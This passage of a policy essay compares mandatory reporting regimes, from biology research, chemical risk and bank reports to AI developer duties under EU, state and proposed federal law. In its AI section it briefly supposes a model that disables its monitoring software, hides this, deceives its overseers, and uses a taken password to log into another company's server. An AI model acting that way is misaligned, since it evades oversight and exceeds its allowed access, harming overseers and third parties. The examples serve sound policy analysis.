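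An experiment that might produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and the government can fund it only after an independent federal board reviews it.

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition.
2. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
3. The funding agency checks the statement and looks for risky proposals that the researcher did not flag.
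4. For a flagged proposal that is in line for money, the researcher and an institutional committee write a full risk assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
5. The federal board makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

Researchers still judge their own work first, but they now have more reason to be careful about answering "no". Each year the board may audit up to 25 percent of these negative statements at random. If one is deliberately false, the institution can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception.

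A laboratory that files one false statement would face at most a one-in-four chance of an audit that year, and less if the board does not use its full allowance. The audits could be more useful for estimating how many statements are wrong than for deterring false ones. Suppose researchers file 10,000 negative statements in a year and the board audits 2,500 at random. If it finds that 25 were wrong, it can estimate that about 100 of the 10,000 were wrong. The 2017 framework could not have produced such an estimate, because nobody routinely examined the proposals that the agencies had not referred.

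The policy also partly addresses GAO's complaint about vague wording. A project "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes they would think possible but highly unlikely don't count. The bird-flu experiment, with its 20 percent chance, would almost certainly qualify, but it is arguable whether a 1 percent chance would.

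The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), argues that the new policy's broad categories could shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. In the same article, Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asks what specific gap another committee would fill. Her question is fair, because the government has never published an estimate of how many risky projects the earlier system missed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) urged the health department to share more about its risk reviews, including, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, the total number of higher-risk projects its agencies support. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

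For now, the suspension matters more than the new procedure. Counting from 20 July, the government has until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their own committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place.

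Private laboratories remain largely outside the scheme. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping this research everywhere in the United States would require a new statute.

### The duty to report "substantial risk"

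Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The only exception is for companies that know the EPA already has the information. A company does not need the agency's permission to go on selling the chemical.

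Reporting is compulsory only once the company recognises that its information points to a substantial risk. The EPA tried to narrow the room for judgement in a policy statement of March 1978, which described a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious and how likely the effect is. Companies could not offset the risk against the chemical's economic benefits. A preliminary result could be enough for a report, even without conclusive proof. Companies had 15 working days to report, which the EPA changed to 30 calendar days in 2003.

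Under the statement, employees also had a personal duty to report any finding whose significance they were able to appreciate, but the company could take over that duty by setting up an internal procedure for collecting and assessing such findings. This made practical sense, because a single laboratory technician may see only one result out of many. It also meant that a worrying result would usually go first to managers and company lawyers, who would decide whether to report it to the EPA.

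If rats given large doses of a solvent develop liver tumours in a study, a toxicologist might call that a serious effect and want to report it. A manager might answer that workers breathe in only a thousandth of the dose, so the risk to people is small. The words "substantial risk" can support either view, and companies complained for years that they could not tell how much weight to give exposure. They also warned that reporting everything would flood the agency with minor findings.

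### An amnesty for late reports

In February 1991 the EPA offered companies a way to correct past omissions through its Compliance Audit Program. Companies that joined agreed to search their files for studies they should have reported and to pay a fixed penalty for each one. The penalty was $15,000 for a study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million per company. Outside the programme, the law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation.

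More than 100 companies signed up and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. The EPA settled most of the resulting cases in 1996 for a total of about $22 million, or roughly $2,000 a study. That average is far below the lower of the two rates because the cap limited the penalties for companies with the most to declare.

The studies submitted under the amnesty are much better evidence of under-reporting than the three referrals in biology. A low referral count may mean only that few projects qualified, whereas companies already had each amnesty study in their files and had not sent it to the EPA, as the law arguably required. The companies also chose which studies to submit, so hostile inspectors could not have inflated the total.

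Still, the figure is not an exact count of violations. At $6,000 each, a company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th study and could submit any number after that at no extra charge. Its lawyers had good reason to include doubtful cases, because submitting a study protected the company from a larger penalty for it later. Some of the 10,000 probably did not meet the legal test. But the total also leaves out companies that never joined and studies that participants overlooked or withheld. It is little help in estimating what share of reportable studies went unreported, because nobody knows how many there were in all.

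The programme gave some support to the companies' complaint about vague standards. In 1991, after companies objected, the EPA suspended the part of its guidance that covered chemicals found in the environment, and it did not issue a revised version until 2003. For those twelve years, a company that found its product in a river had the statute but no settled official explanation of it. The agency published a guide to reporting toxicity studies in 1991, and the volume of late filings may partly reflect companies learning how broadly the EPA read the law. A company that misunderstands the law leaves the regulator as uninformed as one that withholds information deliberately, but misunderstandings call for clearer rules more than for heavier fines.

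### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting synthetic chemical also called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont about a study in which the offspring of rats given PFOA appeared to have eye defects. DuPont then tested the blood of women who worked at the plant and found PFOA in workers who were pregnant or had recently given birth. In at least one case, the chemical had crossed the placenta to the baby.

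DuPont began testing tap water near the plant in 1984 and found PFOA there too. By 1991 it had set its own safety guideline for drinking water, one part per billion, and had results showing that a local supply exceeded it. The company did not give the EPA the 1981 blood results or the water results when it obtained them.

The EPA learned of DuPont's blood and water data in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing the company for local residents and had obtained its internal documents through the courts. In July 2004 the agency brought a case against DuPont, alleging among other things that it had broken section 8(e) by withholding the data. That December it added a charge over blood tests on 12 people who lived near the plant.

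DuPont denied that it had been obliged to report. It argued that PFOA in blood did not show harm to health and so did not support a conclusion of substantial risk. The two sides settled in December 2005 without DuPont admitting liability. The company, which made a profit of about $2 billion that year, agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, a total of $16.5 million. The EPA said it was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under a federal environmental law.

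The DuPont case shows how long a company can keep an important finding to itself even when reporting is compulsory. Twenty years passed between the blood tests and the day the EPA saw them. The amnesty fell in the middle of that period, and under its terms reporting a late human study would have cost no more than $15,000. One case cannot show how often companies withhold information, and this one came to light because residents sued DuPont and their lawyer read through its files. A similar omission by a firm that nobody sued might never have surfaced.

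The vagueness defence is stronger for some of DuPont's findings than for others. The EPA's guidance on environmental contamination was unsettled from 1991 to 2003, and a company might honestly have doubted whether a few parts per billion in tap water amounted to a substantial risk. Yet the results exceeded DuPont's own guideline. DuPont had run the blood tests because it was worried about birth defects, and they showed that the chemical could reach a fetus. The company could reasonably argue that this did not prove harm, but section 8(e) does not require proof. By deciding the question privately, DuPont kept the EPA from considering the blood results alongside the rat study.

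## What happens when everything above a fixed line must be reported?

If a rule had required a report whenever a chemical was found in a worker's blood, DuPont would have had no decision to make in 1981. The drawback is that someone has to read every report such a rule produces. American banking law shows this because banks have worked for decades under both a fixed trigger and a discretionary threshold.

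### Two kinds of bank report

Rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 require a bank to file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The bank must file even if it suspects nothing, so it reports a restaurant depositing a good weekend's takings just as it would a drug dealer.

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on any transaction of $5,000 or more that their own staff judge to be suspicious. Both kinds of report go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which lets police forces, tax investigators and other agencies search them.

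Some customers try to stay under the cash reporting threshold, for instance by splitting $18,000 into two deposits of $9,000. This is called structuring, and it is a federal crime that banks must report as suspicious activity. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each year from 2019 to 2023. Most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know the cash rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many thought this made criminals easier to catch by other means. That benefit depends on the duty to report suspicious activity, because the cash rule alone would not catch the two $9,000 deposits.

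FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 20.6 million and 4.3 million three years earlier, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total is about 72,000 reports a day.

### How many of the reports does anyone open?

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal by the end of 2023. Including the copies that some agencies keep in their own systems, investigators opened fewer than 3 percent of the 167 million during 2023.

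These percentages are a rough guide to how often reports are used. One agency's system records a report as opened whenever a page containing it loads, even if nobody looks at it, but an investigator can read the main details on FinCEN's results screen without leaving a record. Older reports have also had more time to be opened, but even after nine years, investigators had opened only 7.6 percent of those filed in 2014.

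The best defence of the cash reports is that they can be useful even if most are never read, because investigators search them by a suspect's name or date of birth. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies called cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 64 percent also said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

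Cash reports start far fewer investigations than suspicious activity reports. According to FinCEN, 11.7 percent of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 by IRS-CI, the tax authority's criminal investigators, began with a report filed under the Act. Suspicious activity reports started 89.3 percent of those cases and cash reports 9.2 percent. Since banks and other firms filed four and a half times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports, each suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start a case. These figures cover only one agency, and some of the cases may have come from reports filed in earlier years, but neither point can explain so wide a gap. Reports that someone has chosen to send are far more useful for finding unknown problems than reports sent automatically.

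### How penalties can make a bank report everything

That advantage lasts only as long as the bank is selective. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when it is not. In the model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions, reports some to the government and pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be money laundering. The government uses the reports to decide what to investigate.

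A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. The bank cannot be certain which transactions are criminal, so it estimates the likelihood of laundering from a noisy signal, such as an odd pattern of transfers. Suppose it handles 10,000 transactions. A hundred look alarming, and each of these has a 30 percent chance of being laundering. Another 900 look slightly odd, with a 2 percent chance each. The remaining 9,000 look ordinary, with a 1 in 5,000 chance each. On average, about 50 of the 10,000 transactions are laundering.

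A report costs the bank $50 to file. If it fails to report a criminal transaction, there is a one-in-ten chance that the authorities find out and fine it. The bank therefore saves money by reporting whenever

chance of laundering × 0.1 × fine > $50.

A larger fine lowers the chance of laundering at which a report becomes worthwhile:

| Fine | Bank reports if the chance of laundering exceeds | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Share of reports that are laundering |
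|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| $50,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| $5 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 50 | 0.5% |

With no fine, the bank would report nothing. Raising the fine from $5,000 to $50,000 brings in 18 more cases, which may well be worth the extra 900 reports. Raising it to $5 million adds two more cases and 9,000 more reports. At that point the bank is reporting every transaction, so the government can no longer use the reports to decide which ones to investigate, even though the bank still knows which hundred alarmed it.

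So leaving the decision to an organisation's judgement can also flood the recipient with reports. The bank in the bottom row still formally decides for itself what is suspicious, but the fine has made reporting the only safe choice. The result is like a fixed trigger but less useful, because nobody outside the bank can say where the line is. The same calculation is consistent with DuPont's silence, if the company thought it would never be caught.

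American banks show some signs of reporting defensively. The rise in suspicious activity reports is weak evidence of this, since fraud may also have risen. Banks' limited use of exemptions is stronger evidence. The law lets them stop filing cash reports on certain low-risk customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do so, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing. FinCEN's estimates imply that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file. Several banks put the cost at $10 to $81, but even $81 is small beside the FinCEN penalties of fiscal 2025, which came to more than $1.3 billion across three cases.

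Banks also get little help learning what to leave out. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually do not track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure need not have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the reports that Italian banks filed before and after inspections with those of other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits the move from the first row of the table to the second, where more pressure uncovers real cases. It does not rule out the third row, and neither study shows exactly where American banks now stand.

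### Attempts to change the rules in 2025 and 2026

The Treasury set the $10,000 line in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. In 2023 dollars it would have been about $72,880, and GAO calculates that a line keeping pace with prices would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. The rule came to cover smaller sums in real terms because prices rose, not because anyone decided that the government needed to know about them. As early as 1994, GAO's *Money Laundering* described the volume of reports as making analysis difficult, expensive and slow.

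A bill in Congress, H.R. 1799, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026), published by the bankers' association that supports the bill. The bill would also raise some thresholds for suspicious activity, including one from $5,000 to $10,000. A House committee approved it in January 2026 by 30 votes to 24. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has urged the Treasury to raise the thresholds for all such reports in line with inflation.

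Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the present threshold. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76 percent said a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. The IRS adds that the median amount in the cash reports its investigators used was between $12,000 and $12,543, so a $30,000 threshold would have removed more than half of them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because about 65 percent of all cash reports filed in 2023 were for $20,000 or less, and even a random sample of them would have a low median. Agencies opened a larger share of the reports above $50,000 (3.4 percent) than of those below (2.2 percent). But small reports are so numerous that investigators still open more of them in total, and a higher threshold would eliminate some that help investigations.

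Changing the dollar threshold has much less effect on reports that depend on judgement. According to FinCEN analysis published by GAO, doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent. To make banks more selective about which suspicions they report, the government has to change the consequences of wrong decisions.

FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed to do that in April 2026. Under their rules, only "significant or systemic failures" in a bank's anti-money-laundering programme would justify enforcement action, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose to overhaul Bank Secrecy Act compliance* (2026). FinCEN also accepted that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*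 (2026) notes. In Takáts's terms, the proposal lowers the fine a bank can expect for honestly missing a single suspicious transaction. The danger is that it would also make it easier for a bank to deliberately ignore such transactions.

The April proposal did not change the reporting thresholds. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress in July that the Treasury might still raise them (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). This would again give some weight to what the bank knows, while keeping a condition that an examiner can check. In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a proposal to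 lower the threshold at which institutions must keep records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*).

### When an agency can read only 40 files

The trade-off between leaving dangerous projects unreported and overlooking them among too many reports depends on how much the agency can read. Suppose 400 projects are under way and 8 of them are dangerous. If the organisations judge for themselves, they report 40 projects, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Under a fixed trigger, they report 200, including 7 of the dangerous ones. The trigger is clearly better if we consider only what reaches the agency, since it misses one dangerous project instead of four.

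Suppose the agency picks files at random and reads them until it runs out of time. One file in 10 concerns a dangerous project under discretion, compared with 7 in 200, or 3.5 percent, under the trigger.

| Files the agency can read | Dangerous projects found under discretion | Dangerous projects found under the trigger, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 on average | 0.7 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 115 | 4 | 4.0 |
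| 200 | 4 | 7 |

An agency that has time to read 40 files finds all 4 reported dangerous projects under discretion, but an average of only 1.4 under the trigger. The agency would have to read about 115 files before the trigger found more. Extra staff would not help under discretion, because the other 4 dangerous projects were never reported. If heavy penalties frightened every organisation into reporting, the agency would receive 400 files, including all 8 dangerous projects, but reading 40 at random would uncover an average of only 0.8.

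A sensible agency would sort the reports before reading them, and this can reverse the result. Suppose officials skim all 200 reports and pick the 40 that look most worrying to read in full. If those 40 include 5 of the 7 dangerous projects, the trigger finds more of them than discretion does with the same number of full readings. To match discretion, the sort has to put 4 of the 7 in the top 40, almost three times as many as chance would. That is demanding but realistic if the reports contain useful facts.

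If skimming a file takes a tenth as long as reading it in full, skimming 200 files takes up 20 of the agency's 40 full readings. The remaining 20 must then include at least 5 dangerous projects for the trigger to do better. The agency couldn't sort files this way if the form stated only that a project had crossed the line.

Bank investigators get round this problem because they usually search the reports for a name they already have from another source. An agency receiving reports of dangerous projects could do the same after a tip-off or an accident, by looking up what the organisation had told it before. That would help it understand an emergency but do little to prevent the first one. For AI, the size of the problem depends largely on how many models cross a given compute line, because an agency that receives a few dozen reports a year can read them all.

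### Screening foreign investment

Governments that screen foreign investment have kept the number of reports much closer to what they can read. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before taking a large enough stake in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence. The buyer must do this even if it sees no risk. A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it is legally void.

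Officials received 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025, including voluntary ones from outside the 17 sectors. They cleared about 95 percent of those they reviewed at the first stage, which takes up to 30 working days, and called in 56 deals for full assessment. Officials could examine every notification, and the buyers got a legal assurance in return, so even the notifications that led to no further action had some use. A fixed trigger overwhelms an agency only when it brings in more reports than the staff can handle, and about a thousand deals a year is a far smaller load than 26 million bank reports.

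The United States relies more on the parties' own judgement. They must file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) before certain deals, mainly those involving critical technologies or giving a foreign government a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Most other filings are voluntary. Companies still make them because clearance generally protects a deal from later challenge, while the president can order a buyer to sell a company years after an unreported purchase. In 2024 CFIUS received 209 full notices and 116 shorter declarations, and it cleared more than three-quarters of the declarations without asking for a full notice.

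Both governments also look for deals that nobody has reported. In 2023 CFIUS considered 60 such transactions in detail and asked the parties to file in 13 of them. In the year to March 2023, British ministers called in 65 deals, 10 of which had not been reported to them. These figures are only a minimum count of unreported deals, because they exclude any that officials never noticed. Unreported acquisitions are also easier to find than AI models in internal use would be, because a change of ownership usually leaves traces in company registers, stock-exchange announcements and the business press.

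## What must AI developers report today, and who decides?

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to tell the government about a training run, though one briefly did under President Biden. The duties now in force come from the European Union and American states. Most use a fixed amount of training compute to determine which models are covered, then rely on the developer to recognise what it must report about them.

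### The American rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the Commerce Department of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, including planned runs. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to describe how they protected their models from theft and report the results of their safety tests.

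The order also applied to anyone who owned a computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full rated speed, such a cluster would take less than 12 days to reach the training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Officials would therefore have known which companies could cross the threshold, even if a company miscounted its operations or did not disclose a run.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these notices quarterly. A company would have had to list the covered training runs and clusters it had under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had not finalised its proposal by then, so the quarterly notices never began.

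The figure of 10^26 remained in use after the order ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to the order's figure. The states did not copy the order's requirement to give notice of a planned training run.

### A lower line in Europe, and a power to designate

The EU's AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs months ahead, so the deadline can pass before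 training starts. Larkfield's June run, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is 20 times the threshold, so if the company plans to offer the model in Europe, it should notify the Commission in the spring.

A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. A developer that disagrees with the designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission may also raise or lower the threshold.

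Under this arrangement, the developer's own view of its model counts only if an official accepts it. The CIA's practice before 1974 was the opposite. The European rule still has a large gap because it applies only to models that a company places on the EU market, and the Act's preamble leaves out most models used purely for internal work. The model that Larkfield's engineers use every day took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, six times the European threshold, but Larkfield probably does not have to report it as long as nobody outside the company uses or depends on it.

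The developer has more say once a model is in the class. Most large developers follow a Code of Practice that the Commission has endorsed as a way of complying. Under the Code, they should bring in independent evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed in full. The developer decides whether a model meets that test. The developer must have no reason to expect materially different dangers, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant tests, and there must be no known change that could foreseeably raise the risk.

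This exemption saves work on minor updates, and its conditions are more specific than "low risk", the label CIA officials used. But a company that wrongly decides that the new model qualifies will also skip the outside evaluator who might have caught the mistake. The company must still notify the Commission, so officials at least know the model exists and can ask for the evidence behind the comparison.

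### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report what they are doing. CSIS finds that across the states, the strictest bills have likewise failed, while those closest to what companies already do have become law.

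SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also creates three duties that concern particular models or events.

- When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a report on the model.
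- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

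California lets developers decide much of what they report and when. A large developer writes its own explanation of how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. It can also replace the quarterly summaries with yearly ones, for example, and the state would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable. The words "any assessment" could mean that a company that has made none has nothing to send, although large developers are separately expected under the law to have a procedure for assessing internal use.

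New York's RAISE Act became much more like California's SB 53 before it was final. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference in reporting is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states considered making developers hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS, this requirement met fierce opposition in New York and was left out of the final text, while California legislators added it in July 2025 and then removed it. Developers in both states only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

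Illinois's SB 315 is similar in structure to the other two but would also require outside evaluation, so a company could not rely entirely on its own judgement of its safety. The legislature had passed the bill by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed it as awaiting the governor's signature.

None of these state laws would cover Larkfield's internal model as it stands, because training it took less than 10^26 FLOP. But SB 53 counts later training towards the total, so the model would reach that threshold if Larkfield used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it.

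### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the developer

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026. Much of its wording comes from SB 53, but several of the changes move a decision from the company to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

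For example, a developer could still propose a different timetable for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to it. Without that agreement, the summaries would stay quarterly. The bill also calls for a summary of "an assessment", which is harder to read as optional than California's "any assessment".

Another is the meaning of "substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a new public report. The FRONTIER Act gives examples, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's parameters for anyone to download, and requires the Under Secretary to set criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The developer would still apply those criteria to its own models, but an official who thought it had applied them wrongly could cite a published standard, whereas in California each company sets its own.

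SB 53 expects a large developer to review the risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, the undefined term that Kwon and Casper criticised. The federal bill also drops that word and refers only to internal use. Larkfield could no longer argue that use by 300 engineers is not "extensive", though it might still argue that a handful of researchers trying out a model are testing it, not yet using it.

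The Under Secretary would have less freedom than the European Commission in one respect, because the bill lets the official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Its sponsors may have expected training runs to grow, in which case a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary models, much as inflation has brought more ordinary transactions over the $10,000 cash threshold in banking. But compute may not keep tracking danger, and if a dangerous model appeared below 10^26 FLOP, the Commerce Department could not bring it into the scheme unless Congress passed another law.

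The duties would increase with a developer's spending and revenue. Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report at release and report incidents. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also register, send in the summaries on internal use and hire an auditor each year. Licensed outside assessors would also examine the safety measures of companies with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue.

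Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act combines reporting with a power to stop a project. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's training, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill measures by the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's rival draft. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the company could seek a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $10 million a day. Anthropic's draft would instead require the department to persuade a judge before an order took effect.

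### When the clock starts

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. The intelligence agencies' 14-day deadline, for example, starts only when an agency decides that an activity is significant.

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would allow 72 hours from when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Suppose that on 1 October Larkfield's new model disables some of the software that monitors it and hides what it has done. An engineer finds the altered logs on 3 October. The company's investigators take until 31 October to conclude that the model deceived its overseers in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In California, Larkfield could say that it discovered the incident on 31 October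 and report on 15 November. Under the federal bill, a court might well decide that the logs were enough to establish a reasonable belief on 3 October, so the report would have been due on 6 October.

Under the federal wording, a company with three days to report will sometimes send in a half-understood event that turns out to be a bug. That drawback seems acceptable if officials can read the reports, and the bill lets developers amend them later. The federal fine is also much heavier than the states' fines, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Withholding a report for 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

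The FRONTIER Act would also count more events as incidents. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over the model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The bill would remove that condition. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that an earlier draft allowed 15 days to report them. A warning is most useful before anyone is hurt, and a company can learn that a model has been stolen long before anyone uses it to cause harm.

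Some terms are still open to interpretation. The federal bill, for example, does not define "loss of control". If Larkfield's new model takes a password and logs in to another company's server, a cautious lawyer would report it as a loss of control, while a less cautious one would treat it as a quickly fixed permissions error without reporting it. In California, the login would probably not need to be reported unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived Larkfield to do it.

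### Reporting what a model does, whatever its size

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed letting the Commerce Secretary decide which models are covered, instead of writing a compute figure into the law. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary set "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Larkfield's internal model could be designated, but only if the Secretary knew enough about it to see that it met the thresholds.

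The developer of a designated model would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a listed event has occurred. The list includes attempts by the model to escape human oversight or gain unauthorised access to computer systems, which would plainly cover the login. It also includes new capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or speeding up AI research unprompted. The developer would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented harm, for instance when a user could have caused serious harm with the model but had no wish to. Near misses reveal a weakness before it kills anyone, which is why aviation authorities have long collected reports of them.

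The wording on belief in Moran's bill is slightly more favourable to companies than the wording in the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill arguably requires that someone at the company actually believed the event had happened, so a company that avoided drawing the obvious conclusion would have a defence. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be enough that the company had learned the facts.

The bill tries to encourage honest reporting by limiting how a report can be used against the company that sent it. The government could not use the report to regulate the company or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting duty, and people suing the company could not use the report as evidence. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm and pursue the company with evidence obtained elsewhere. These limits address some of the reasons for silence that Kolt and colleagues listed, especially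 the fear of helping litigants. However, a regulator who learned of reckless conduct from the company's own report would need to prove it some other way.

The bill could also produce too many reports. Its clauses on weapons and cyberattacks apply only where the danger is serious, but its clause on escaping oversight has no such limit. Read literally, that clause covers a coding model that tries to get round a blocked command, because the model is attempting to "circumvent safeguards". A company running thousands of such models could see this every day, and the penalty is up to $2 million for each day of a violation. In Takáts's model of bank reporting, a company reports everything when fines are heavy and reports cost little to file. The Secretary would have to issue guidelines, and the AI Incident Reporting Act requires him to minimise ambiguity and needless reports, so the number of reports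 would depend heavily on how well he wrote them.

The bill excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless that behaviour indicates how the model would behave in ordinary use. This keeps companies from being punished for testing thoroughly. But the developer must judge whether the exclusion applies, which is difficult because such tests are usually meant to show how a model might behave in ordinary use.

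### Which laws require notice before training begins?

Of the laws now in force, only the EU's can require a company to tell government about a training run before it starts, and only if the company knows in advance that the run will cross the law's threshold. Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, explicitly required such advance reporting. The American laws and bills that followed tie their duties to a model's release, its internal use or an incident.

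Registration under the FRONTIER Act comes closest. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file with the Commerce Department. But the statement lists the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, not its training runs. A newcomer also would not have to file before its first run, because it becomes a frontier developer only once it has begun to train a frontier model, and it then has 90 days to register.

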